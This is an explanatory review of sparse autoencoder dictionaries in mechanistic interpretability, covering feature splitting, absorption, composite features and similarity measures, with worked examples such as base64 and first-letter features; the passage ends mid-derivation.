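# Redundant and overlapping features in sparse dictionaries, and how they are grouped into concepts

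## Sparse dictionaries and the ways learned features overlap

When a trained neural network processes a word or an image, each layer produces an activation, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A sparse dictionary is a large set of directions chosen so that every activation is approximately a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the internal procedures of trained networks, hope that each direction will stand for something a person can name, such as text in Arabic script, and often it does. But dictionaries with thousands or millions of entries also contain many that overlap, such as near-copies, fragments of one broader concept, and blends of several concepts. Researchers disagree about whether this redundancy reflects something in the network or comes from how they train the dictionary, and the answer affects how they should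 group the entries into concepts.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

The obvious unit to study is the neuron, one number in a layer's activation. Some neurons have a clear meaning, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Knowing only that this neuron is active gives very little information about the input.

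The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than its activation has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and letting these directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced this effect by training tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer, it began to store the extra ones too, in overlapping directions.

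Overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, a readout along a neighbouring direction picks up some of it. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features, each present with probability $p$, share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. Reading positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second recovers both exactly, except when both are present and cancel to zero. This happens with probability $p^2$, or about once in ten thousand inputs if each feature is present on 1% of them. The best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. Superposition is therefore worthwhile only when features are sparse and the readout is nonlinear, for example one using the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

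Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features are stored at right angles to each other across two neurons, but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons are polysemantic even though the features do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues give a different counterexample, with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features that each predict a different next word. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the neuron that fires for two. A dictionary with more directions than dimensions therefore rests on the hypothesis that the network uses superposition. This hypothesis has good support in toy models and indirect support in large ones.

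### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a network does store features as overlapping directions, a researcher can try to recover those directions from the activations alone. The usual instrument is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to copy the activations of a larger one through a bottleneck of sparsity. It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a value for every entry $i$ in the dictionary:

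$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

Here $W_e$ is a matrix of weights, and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are constant offsets. An entry fires when its value is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the entries that fired:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$, of length 1, is the decoder direction of entry $i$. Training adjusts the weights of both halves to make the following quantity small, on average over a large sample of activations:

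$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The squared distance is the reconstruction error, and the sum is the sparsity penalty. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much error a researcher will accept to get fewer and weaker firings. Each $d_i$ has a fixed length because training could otherwise shrink all the values and lengthen all the directions in proportion, which would push the penalty toward zero without changing the reconstruction.

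Researchers also choose a dictionary's width, which is its number of entries, and how many entries are active at once. Both choices recur in the dispute over redundancy. Bricken and colleagues collected 8 billion activations from a layer with 512 neurons and trained dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072. The penalty controls the number of active entries only indirectly, through $\lambda$. A later design called TopK keeps the $K$ largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) use on a language model in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, fixes the average number of active entries over a batch of inputs and lets the number vary for single inputs. One of the dictionaries that Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examine in *A is for Absorption* has about 16,000 entries, of which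 59 on average are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word).

### Learned features and model features

The word "feature" has two meanings in this literature. A learned feature is one unit of a sparse dictionary, consisting of a rule for when it fires and the direction it adds to the reconstruction. A model feature is a property that the network represents or uses, whether or not any dictionary has a unit for it. Some authors, including Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, use "latent" only for learned features. The difference matters when someone finds, say, fifty learned features for one concept, because the network might distinguish fifty things, or it might have one model feature that the dictionary has split into fifty pieces.

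The training objective has terms for reconstruction and sparsity but none for the model's own features, and the researcher sets the dictionary's width. Shi and colleagues relay a caution from the developers of Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of sparse autoencoders, that many of the learned features probably overlap and that a dictionary of 30 million features would not establish that the network has 30 million.

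Some of this ambiguity would remain with any amount of data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two model features always occur together, no objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions. In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) give a small example of a more general problem, which is that different sets of concepts can produce identical observations. Suppose an observer sees two outcomes, each half of the time. There could be two equally common concepts, each with its own outcome, or there could be one concept that is present three quarters of the time and yields the first outcome in two thirds of its cases, alongside a rarer concept that always yields the second. Squires and Ravikumar also cite findings that the same autoencoder design can extract very different concepts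 from the same data when it starts from a different random point.

However, effects on the model's output provide independent evidence for learned features, because the training objective does not take into account what a direction does later in the network. When Bricken and colleagues subtracted the contribution of a learned feature for Arabic script, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters and hardly anything else. This shows that the feature is connected to something the model does, but not that it is a unit of the model, because half of a model feature, or a blend of two, would also have sensible effects.

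### Splitting, absorption and composite features

Three kinds of mismatch between learned and model features have names, and Bussmann and colleagues give a convenient example of each.

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary has several narrower features in place of one feature in a smaller dictionary. For example, a small dictionary may have one feature for punctuation marks, while a larger one has separate features for full stops, commas and question marks, and none for punctuation in general.

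Feature absorption occurs when a general learned feature fails to fire on some of its cases because a more specific feature supplies its direction instead. For example, a feature for female names may fire on "Mary", "Jane" and "Sarah" but not on "Lily", because a dedicated "Lily" feature supplies the "female name" direction along with its own.

A composite feature is a learned feature that represents a combination of model features that often occur together. For example, a dictionary may contain "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle", even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

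The objective can favour such a blend because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the "red" and "triangle" directions are at right angles, and each contributes a value of 1 when a red triangle appears. Two separate learned features then incur a penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$. A composite feature whose direction lies halfway between them adds the same vector with a value of only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, which cuts the penalty by about 30% and activates one feature instead of two. Sparsity can therefore produce composites even when the network has none. However, a given composite may not have arisen this way, since a network might well have its own model feature for a combination that matters to its task.

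### What makes two features near-duplicates

Overlap between two learned features can be measured in several ways, depending on which of their properties are compared. Suvorikova and colleagues set out three measures, which they apply to pairs of features from different dictionaries as a step towards matching whole dictionaries by a technique called optimal transport. The formulas work equally well for two features $j$ and $k$ in the same dictionary.

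The cosine of the decoder directions compares what the features add to the reconstruction. For vectors of length 1 it is the inner product:

$$s_{\mathrm{dec}}(j,k) = \langle d_j, d_k\rangle$$

It equals 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Normalised co-activation compares firing patterns, with $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over inputs:

$$\rho(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j f_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[f_k^2]}}$$

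This runs from 0, for features that never fire together, to 1, for features whose values always rise and fall in proportion. Causal similarity compares effects on the output. Let $F$ be the part of the network that turns the activation into an output. Deleting feature $j$'s contribution changes the output by $\Delta_j(x) = F(x - f_j(x)\,d_j) - F(x)$. Write $r_j$ for the typical size of that change, the square root of the average of $|\Delta_j(x)|^2$ over inputs. The similarity of two features is then

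$$s_{\mathrm{caus}}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_j \cdot \Delta_k]}{r_j\, r_k}$$

Its range is from $-1$, for exactly opposite effects, to 1.

A fourth measure, the Jaccard index, uses only whether a feature fires and disregards how strongly. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) applies it to learned features. If $j$ fires on $n_j$ tokens, $k$ on $n_k$, and both on $n_{jk}$, then

$$J(j,k) = \frac{n_{jk}}{n_j + n_k - n_{jk}}$$

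which is the number of tokens where both fire divided by the number where at least one does.

If a general feature fires with value 1 on 100 tokens, and a specific feature fires with value 1 on 25 of those tokens, their co-activation is $25/\sqrt{100 \times 25} = 0.5$ and their Jaccard index is $25/100 = 0.25$. *The Geometry of Concepts* also lists the overlap coefficient, which divides the number of shared tokens by the smaller of the two counts. Here it is $25/25 = 1$, the maximum. Co-activation can also change with firing strength. If the general feature fires at 3 on the 25 shared tokens and at 1 on the other 75, co-activation rises to about 0.87, while the Jaccard index stays at 0.25.

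Two features can have the same decoder direction but never fire together, if one fires when a certain signal is weak and the other when it is strong. Their cosine is then 1 and their co-activation is 0. Conversely, two features at right angles that always fire in proportion have cosine 0 and co-activation 1. Reconstruction is perfect in both cases. Suvorikova and colleagues use these two examples to prove that neither measure constrains the other.

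Causal similarity does not fully determine whether two features are redundant. If the rest of the network acts linearly, causal similarity equals the features' co-activation multiplied by the cosine between their directions after the network has transformed them. Features that never fire together therefore score 0, even if each changes the output in exactly the same way when it fires. Two directions with a cosine of 0.98 before the transformation can also have opposite effects on the output. Suvorikova and colleagues construct such a pair, in which the directions share a large component that later layers discard and differ by a small component that later layers use.

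Features with similar activations can have different output weights. Bricken and colleagues matched features between dictionaries trained on two copies of their language model that differed only in random starting point. One pair, which fires on an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, had an activation correlation of 0.98, but the correlation between their weights on possible next tokens was negative. The two features for Arabic script scored 0.91 on activations and 0.23 on output weights. Much of the gap seems to be noise from tokens that the model would never have predicted. When Bricken and colleagues weighted each feature's activity by its effect on the tokens that actually came next, similarity in effects agreed well with similarity in activations. Comparing features by their effect on the output therefore also requires deciding which outputs to count.

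*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues against comparing features by their encoder weights, on the ground that these act as gates and only decoder weights carry what a feature writes into the network. In Neel Nanda's replication, printed with Bricken and colleagues' paper, more than half of the learned features fired extremely rarely, and almost all of these rare features had the same encoder weights but different decoder weights.

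How much redundancy researchers report depends heavily on the test. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) measured the cosine similarity between nearest neighbours. It found no large share of extremely close pairs in dictionaries for language models, but a meaningful fraction in dictionaries for the image network Inception-v1. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examined clusters instead of pairs, using published dictionaries for the language models GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. It counted how many dimensions each cluster needs to retain 80% of its variance. The typical cluster had 2.18 times as many learned features as dimensions in GPT-2, and 1.67 times as many in Mistral-7B. The two results are compatible because three directions in a plane can be well apart from one another, even though two are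 enough to span it. However, the 80% cut-off is generous, and the discarded variance may contain what distinguishes the features.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) used the Jaccard index to flag learned features as potentially redundant if they scored above 0.5 with their closest sibling, meaning a feature under the same parent in a hierarchy. It flagged about 1,700 features in a dictionary for the image model CLIP and about 700 in a dictionary for another image model, DINO. The paper acknowledges that highly similar features are hard to tell from truly redundant ones automatically. The general and specific pair above has a Jaccard index of 0.25, so this test would count the two features as distinct, but their overlap coefficient is 1, the highest possible. Whether two features count as duplicates therefore depends on the chosen measure and, in practice,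 on a threshold.

The choice of grouping method also affects which features end up together. In an idealised split, a broad feature is replaced by narrow ones that share its direction but fire on separate subsets of its tokens. Grouping by cosine reunites these narrow features, but grouping by co-activation doesn't, because no two fire on the same token. When two independent properties tend to appear together, such as a colour and a shape, co-activation groups their features into one concept, while cosine keeps them separate. Merging learned features can shorten a dictionary or make an attribution graph (a diagram of which features contributed to one output) small enough to read. The appropriate way to group them depends on whether the overlap comes from the sparsity penalty, the width of the dictionary, the random initialisation or a structure that the network really has.

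## One base64 feature that becomes several in a larger dictionary

The best-known example of feature splitting is base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as text with 64 characters: the uppercase and lowercase letters, the ten digits, + and /. Base64 text looks random to a human reader. Bricken and colleagues trained a series of dictionaries on the same layer of their small language model, increasing the number of features while keeping the sparsity penalty fixed. The dictionary with 512 features had one for base64, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

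The single base64 feature in the smallest dictionary seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. The next dictionary has three features that together cover roughly the same tokens. One fires mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third feature's pattern was unclear until Bricken and colleagues noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. They then decoded the strings that most activated each feature. The decoded strings for the third feature contained stretches of ASCII text, while those for the letter and digit features did not.

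The letter and digit features also have slightly different effects on the output. Both make typical base64 tokens more likely, but the digit feature gives much less weight to further digits. Bricken and colleagues trace this to the tokeniser, which joins neighbouring digits, so that "89" is always one token. The token after a single-digit token therefore can't be a digit, and the model has learned this. The split follows a distinction that the model uses, but the model need not have a separate feature for digits in base64. One feature for base64 and another for single digits could together produce the same predictions.

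Splitting also explains several odd features in the narrowest dictionaries that each fire on every instance of one token, such as "P" at the start of a word. They are odd because the model could predict what usually follows a token without using this layer. In wider dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found many features for "P" in different contexts, each with its own effect on the output. They concluded that the narrow dictionary had collapsed these into one.

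### Mapping features with similar directions

To see how the fragments relate to one another, Bricken and colleagues used UMAP to plot the decoder directions from all three dictionaries on one two-dimensional map. UMAP is designed to keep points close together on the map if they are close in the original space. The base64 features formed a tight cluster, and so did the features for Arabic script.

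Towards Monosemanticity uses firing patterns to trace which features split into which. For each pair, it computes the cosine similarity of the two features' values on only the tokens where one of them fires, repeats this for the tokens where the other fires, and keeps the larger result. This lets a narrow feature match a broad one that also fires on many other tokens. The paper links pairs that score above about 0.4, a threshold chosen to keep the graph readable. The links traced from three features for technical writing in the smallest dictionary do not form a tree, since some narrow features descend from more than one broad feature. The narrow features also make more specific predictions. A feature for "the" in mathematical prose raises the probability of words such as "denominator" and "theorem", whereas one from a larger dictionary, for "the" in writing on machine learning, raises the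 probability of "dataset" and "classifier".

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues found the same pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024). They trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on activations from halfway through the model. One "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. The decoder directions nearest to that of the Golden Gate Bridge feature belonged to features for places in the city, such as Alcatraz. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and features for tourist destinations abroad, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still.

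Such neighbourhoods don't always have clear borders. The features around one for immunology fell into distinct groups, including one for legal and social immunity that was well separated from the medical ones. The features around one for inner conflict did not form separate clusters, although themes such as weighing trade-offs and feeling guilt occupied different regions. Anyone listing the concepts in a neighbourhood like the second has to choose where to divide it.

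Wider dictionaries also contain some features that are not fragments of features in smaller ones. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake features in the two larger dictionaries but no counterpart in the smallest. The model could list all the London boroughs, but a search of even the largest dictionary found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it occurred in text. The chance of having one passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features (those that still fire), of which the largest dictionary had only about 12 million.

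### Clusters in the model or combinations in the dictionary

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of features, many of which form tight clusters in the model itself. They argued that features with similar consequences should have similar directions. For example, a model may distinguish full stops in several contexts, but after any of them it should usually predict a space and a capital letter, so the neuron activity should be similar. A narrow dictionary has too few features to represent every member of a cluster, so it summarizes them, while a wider one separates them. If this is right, choosing the exact width matters less than it might seem.

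In *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* (2024), Demian Till proposed that the sparsity penalty produces the clusters. Suppose the model has separate features for the token "the", for mathematical prose and for physics writing, and their directions are nearly at right angles. A wide dictionary could lower its penalty by using spare entries for frequent combinations, such as "the" in mathematical prose. An even wider dictionary would have room for rarer combinations, such as "the" in mathematical prose about topology, and the features would appear to split.

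The penalty falls for the same reason as in the red triangle example, where a merged direction cut it from 2 to about 1.41. In general, if two features at right angles have values $a$ and $b$, coding them separately gives a penalty of $a + b$ (before multiplying by $\lambda$), while coding them with one direction along their sum gives $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$, which is always less. For $n$ features of value 1, the penalties are $n$ and $\sqrt{n}$, so combining more features reduces the penalty more. However, a composite direction fits only one ratio of $a$ to $b$. If the ratio varies from input to input, Till expects the dictionary to acquire several slightly different composites for the same pair.

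The saving also depends on the separate features staying off when the composite fires. One reader asked Till how an encoder could arrange this, and another supplied a solution. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 when the respective feature is present and 0 when it is absent. Three units can then compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad \sqrt{2}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

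They fire for the first feature alone, for the second alone, and for both together, and no two of them ever fire at once.

A composite takes up an entry that could represent another feature. Suppose a dictionary has only three entries, and the model has a third feature that occurs by itself, also with value 1 and at right angles to the other two. Replacing the third feature's entry with a composite lowers the penalty by about $0.59\lambda$ each time the pair occurs, but adds a squared error of 1 each time the third feature occurs. The composite gives the lower loss once the pair is about 16 times as common as the third feature with $\lambda = 0.1$, or about 5 times as common with $\lambda = 0.3$. (Both figures allow for the slight undershoot in values that the penalty causes.) A dictionary with eleven features for San Francisco and none for many London boroughs fits this account. It also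 fits the conjecture of Bricken and colleagues, because any dictionary that is too small will lack features for rare concepts.

The fragments could be close together even if the model's own features had no clusters, because composites that share components point in similar directions. If the components are equally strong and at right angles, two composites that share one of their two components have a cosine of 1/2, and two that share two of their three have a cosine of 2/3. Clusters would therefore tighten as the features became narrower.

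In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested Till's argument on artificial data, because nobody knows the true features of a language model. Each data point combined one of two features from one set with one of two from another, like a colour and a shape. They used a tiny network to compress these four features into two numbers, then trained sparse autoencoders on the result. The autoencoders mostly learned the four combinations, across a hundredfold range of penalties and learning rates. When 75% of the data points contained a single feature, the autoencoders found the true features more often, but still not reliably.

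The experiment shows that the objective can produce composites from data that has simpler parts. But the setting favours composites, because two sets of two features have only four combinations, no more than the number of features. Two sets of ten would have 100 combinations but only 20 features. Anders and colleagues expect autoencoders to recover the true features when each combination is rare enough.

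Till doubted that any penalty strength would avoid composites while keeping the dictionary sparse. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), however, found that autoencoders learn the correct features when the right number of entries are active at once, and mix correlated features when too few or too many are. It also found that most dictionaries in use have too few active entries.

Till's remedy was to add a penalty on decoder directions that are not at right angles. If the model's features are nearly orthogonal, this should reduce reconstruction quality only slightly and should bring back components such as "the". One reader tried it on a one-layer model and reported that the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, with about the same number of active entries. That is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the new features were the components. The penalty did not help in the toy model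 of Anders and colleagues. The four composites in that model form the same cross as the four true features, rotated by 45 degrees, so a penalty on the angles between directions is the same for both sets.

### Why an optimal dictionary has no hierarchies

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives what the training objective implies about dictionaries at a local optimum, where no small change would lower the loss. The theory does not assume which features a model has. It uses the standard sparse autoencoder objective but lets the values for each activation be any nonnegative numbers.

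For features that are off on some inputs, the main condition has a simple form. Let $m_k$ be the average value of feature $k$ over the data, and let

$$g_k(x) = \frac{f_k(x)}{m_k} - 1$$

This is $-1$ when the feature is off, 0 when it is at its average, and positive above that. Write $g(x)$ for the list of these numbers for all $n$ features, and $\cos\theta_{jk}$ for the cosine between the decoder directions of features $j$ and $k$. At an optimum, every feature $j$ must satisfy

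$$-\big(\cos\theta_{j1}, \ldots, \cos\theta_{jn}\big) \in \mathrm{conv}\{\, g(x) : f_j(x) = 0 \,\}$$

where $\mathrm{conv}$, the convex hull, is the set of all weighted averages of the points in the braces. In words, take all the inputs on which feature $j$ is off and record how active the other features are on each. Some weighted average of these records must equal the cosines between $j$'s direction and the others, with the signs reversed.

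Dorrell's example of a hierarchy is a "dog" feature $j$ and a "labrador" feature $k$ that fires only when "dog" does. So $g_k$ is $-1$ on every input where "dog" is off, and any weighted average of it over those inputs is also $-1$. The condition then requires $\cos\theta_{jk} = 1$, so the two directions coincide. An optimal dictionary therefore never has a feature that fires only when another feature with a different direction does.

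Such a pair is unstable. If the two directions are at right angles, tilting the "labrador" direction slightly towards "dog" leaves the reconstruction unchanged, provided the value of "dog" drops to compensate whenever "labrador" fires. The value of "dog" falls in proportion to the tilt, while the value of "labrador" rises only in proportion to the square of the tilt, so a small tilt lowers the total penalty. This works because "dog" is always active when "labrador" is, so its value can be lowered. If "labrador" sometimes fired alone, the value of "dog" would have to go below zero on those inputs, which the objective does not allow.

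A dictionary can become stable through splitting, in which each breed has its own feature and no general "dog" feature remains. The breed features are then mutually exclusive, and Dorrell shows that such features are stable if their directions are at right angles, or at any angles if each is off at least half the time. A dictionary can also become stable through absorption, in which "dog" stops firing on labradors and becomes a feature for the remaining dogs. An optimal dictionary cannot keep "dog" and leave the labrador direction in its reconstruction error, because by a similar condition it would have to mix some of that direction into "dog".

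A general base64 feature and a narrower one for base64 that encodes ASCII text would be related in the same way as "dog" and "labrador". Under this objective, a dictionary could not contain both, even if the network had both. So the absence of a general base64 feature from a wide dictionary is not evidence that the network lacks one.

Dorrell checked the condition on a published dictionary for GPT-2. Among 3,700 sufficiently active features, no pair violated it on the dictionary's training dataset, but some pairs did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On French text, a feature for French loan words fires very widely, including every time a grammatical feature for "as" or "like" fires, so the two form a hierarchy. These violations show that pairs can fail the test, but the test is lenient. The condition depends on the range of values and not on how often they occur, so a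 pair can pass if the child fires without the parent just a few times.

The same reasoning applies to very wide dictionaries. If two entries fire for one activation, a single new entry pointing from the constant offset to that activation could reconstruct it equally well with a smaller penalty. Two activations can share such an entry only if they lie on the same ray from the offset. With unlimited width, an optimal dictionary therefore needs only one entry for each ray of data, and it can ignore activations very close to the offset. When Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 entries on points arranged in a cross, only four entries became active, one for each arm. Splitting can therefore stop if the data lie on a few rays, but if base64 activations spread in many directions, it would continue almost to the level of single tokens.

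Existing dictionaries are far below this limit. Dorrell's guarantee that every local optimum is also a global one requires about $N^2/2$ entries for $N$ activations, or around $3 \times 10^{19}$ for the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used.

The theory's assumptions also don't always hold in practice. A real sparse autoencoder computes its values with a simple encoder, which may be unable to produce the ideal ones, and designs such as TopK limit the number of active entries instead of penalising their sum. The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can meet them and still not be optimal. Dorrell's argument does show that splitting would follow from this objective whether or not the model's own features form clusters, so the number of base64 features is poor evidence of how many distinctions the model makes. Effects on the output, such as the different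 predictions after digits, are better evidence.

### Grouping a whole dictionary at once

The maps of base64 and San Francisco features covered selected neighbourhoods. *The Geometry of Concepts* was an early attempt to measure whether related features lie close together across an entire dictionary. It used a dictionary of about 16,000 features for the middle of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The researchers ran 50,000 documents through the model and grouped features by co-occurrence, without using their directions. Two features co-occurred if both fired in the same block of 256 tokens, so features for letters and digits in base64 could end up in the same group even if they never fire on the same token.

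The researchers used these counts to compute an affinity for each pair of features, then divided the features into clusters, which they called lobes by analogy with the brain. With two clusters, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose cluster split roughly into one for chat and other dialogue and one for long scientific papers. The code and mathematics lobe appeared with all five measures of co-occurrence they tried. The phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation applied to yes-or-no variables, matched the geometry best.

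The researchers compared the lobes with the decoder directions in two ways. First, they regrouped the features by cosine similarity and measured how much the two groupings had in common. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above what they got by shuffling the labels of the cosine clusters. Second, they used a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, and it did 74 standard deviations better than it did with random directions. Features that appear in the same documents therefore tend to point in similar directions.

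These baselines rule out only the weak alternative that directions are unrelated to co-occurrence. With thousands of features, even a loose relation can lie hundreds of standard deviations from chance, so the figures do not show that the lobes have sharp borders. The researchers also chose the number of lobes, and blocks of 256 tokens reflect the topic or genre of a document much more than single concepts. The map also cannot be used to distinguish clusters in the model from composites in the dictionary. If many learned features were composites with "this is code" as a component, they would fire in the same documents and have similar directions, and the map would show a code lobe.

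A search for parallelograms in the same work comes closer to testing for composites. If learned features were simple sums, the step from "the" in mathematics to "the" in physics should equal the step from "a" in mathematics to "a" in physics, so the four directions should form a parallelogram. The researchers first searched the decoder directions and found mostly noise. They then turned to the model's own activations for pairs of related words, such as countries and their capitals. Parallelograms there became much clearer after they removed directions unrelated to meaning, such as one that tracked word length. Similar directions may also have hidden parallelograms in the first search, so its noisy result is only weak evidence against composites.

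## First-letter features that fail to fire where they should

When a learned feature for base64 or mathematical prose does not fire on a token, it is hard to tell whether the feature missed a case or the token lies outside the concept. Chanin and colleagues avoided this problem by studying first letters. A token's first letter can be read from the token itself, so they could label every token in a model's vocabulary and check exactly which ones a "starts with S" feature misses.

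### Spelling as a test with known answers

The main experiments used Gemma 2 2B with the Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 entries. Each prompt contained a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", then an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:", which the model should complete with "D". The model does this well for both short and long tokens.

For each of the 26 letters, they also trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and learns the weights from labelled examples. They then picked the learned feature whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's and compared the two as classifiers using the F1 score. This score combines precision (the share of tokens the classifier fires on that start with the letter) and recall (the share of tokens starting with the letter that it fires on). No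 dictionary matched the probes. The letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in dictionaries with few active entries, and low precision and high recall in those with many. No single setting was best for all letters.

The pattern of a feature's misses is more informative than the gap between the feature and a probe, which is expected because the probe is trained on the labels. In one dictionary for layer 3, feature 6510 looks like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. In a sample prompt it fires on "snake", "soggy", "steam", "soccer" and "sax", but not on "short", even though the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, compared with 0.52 for feature 6510, but it fires about five times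 as strongly, so it adds about as much of the S direction to the reconstruction.

To test whether the model uses the "S" part of the "short" feature (feature 1085) to name the first letter, Chanin and colleagues set features to zero one at a time and measured the change in the model's raw score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. Removing feature 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while no other feature changed it by as much as 0.5. When they removed the component along the S probe from feature 1085's direction and repeated the test, the effect disappeared, so the model was using that component to name the letter.

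Feature 6510's failure to fire on "short" is an example of feature absorption, which differs from an ordinary split. In an ordinary split, found in another of the dictionaries, one feature fires on tokens starting with lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with uppercase "L", so the two together cover the letter. With absorption, a person could not guess the exception for "short" from the words on which feature 6510 does fire.

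### Counting absorbed tokens

To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues first identify the main features for each letter, so that they don't count splits as absorption. They train classifiers on one learned feature, then two, and so on, and stop when adding another raises the F1 score by 0.03 or less. For the letter L in the dictionary just mentioned, the second feature adds about 0.08 and each later one adds less than 0.01, so L has two main features.

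They then collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main features fire, and estimate how much each active feature contributes to the model's answer. A token counts as absorbed if one feature has the largest effect by a margin of at least 1.0 and the cosine similarity between that feature's direction and the probe is above 0.025. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens the probe classifies correctly.

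The thresholds come from manual inspection, but the paper reports that any margin between 0.5 and 3 would work about as well. The rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out tokens on which several features jointly represent the first letter, and tokens on which the main feature fires weakly instead of not at all. The rate also can't be measured after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will give its answer, and changing the original word's activation has little effect.

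Wider dictionaries and sparser ones had higher absorption rates. The rates showed no clear trend across layers and varied widely between letters. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in dictionaries, some of them TopK, that they trained for two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, Jakub Dvořák reports a mean absorption rate of 3.2% for dictionaries of about 16,000 entries at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The rate fell from 12.7% with 22 active entries per token to 1.0% with 445. Rates this low suggest that absorption explains only part of the poor recall.

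Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, tested more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs with a modified absorption metric. It measures how much each feature contributes to the reconstruction along the probe's direction, instead of deleting features. It works at every layer and can detect partial absorption and absorption by several features at once. Scores got worse in every design as width rose from about 4,000 to 65,000 entries, though only slightly in one that trains general features separately. Allowing more active entries reduced absorption, but it also tends to lower the precision of the letter features.

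Transcoders have the same problem. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) compared them with sparse autoencoders at four layers of Gemma 2 2B. Absorption scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, ranged from 24 to 36 for the autoencoders and from 19 to 53 for the transcoders. The margins of error were 13 to 30 points, too wide to tell which absorbs less. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare because the definitions vary. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, for example, counts a token as fully absorbed if the main features do not fire and one other feature supplies at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe.

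### How a child takes over its parent's direction

Let $a_1$ be the direction of a parent feature, such as "starts with S", and $a_2$ that of a child, such as "short". Both have length 1 and they are at right angles. The child never occurs without the parent, so an activation contains $a_1$, or $a_1 + a_2$, or neither. The natural dictionary reads and writes each feature along its own direction, and both entries fire when the child is present. An absorbing dictionary uses different encoder directions $e$ and decoder directions $d$:

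$$e_1 = a_1 - a_2, \quad d_1 = a_1, \qquad e_2 = a_2, \quad d_2 = a_1 + a_2$$

| Activation | Parent entry | Child entry | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | $1$ | $0$ | $a_1$ |
| $a_1 + a_2$ | $1 - 1 = 0$ | $1$ | $a_1 + a_2$ |

The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, and the child's tokens need one active entry instead of two.

Chanin and colleagues prove that training can move towards this solution gradually. Let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1, with $e_1 = a_1 - \delta a_2$ and $d_2 = a_2 + \delta a_1$. When both features are present, the parent entry fires at $1 - \delta$ and the child entry at 1, and the reconstruction is still exact. If both are present with probability $p_{11}$ and the parent alone with probability $p_{10}$, the average sparsity penalty is

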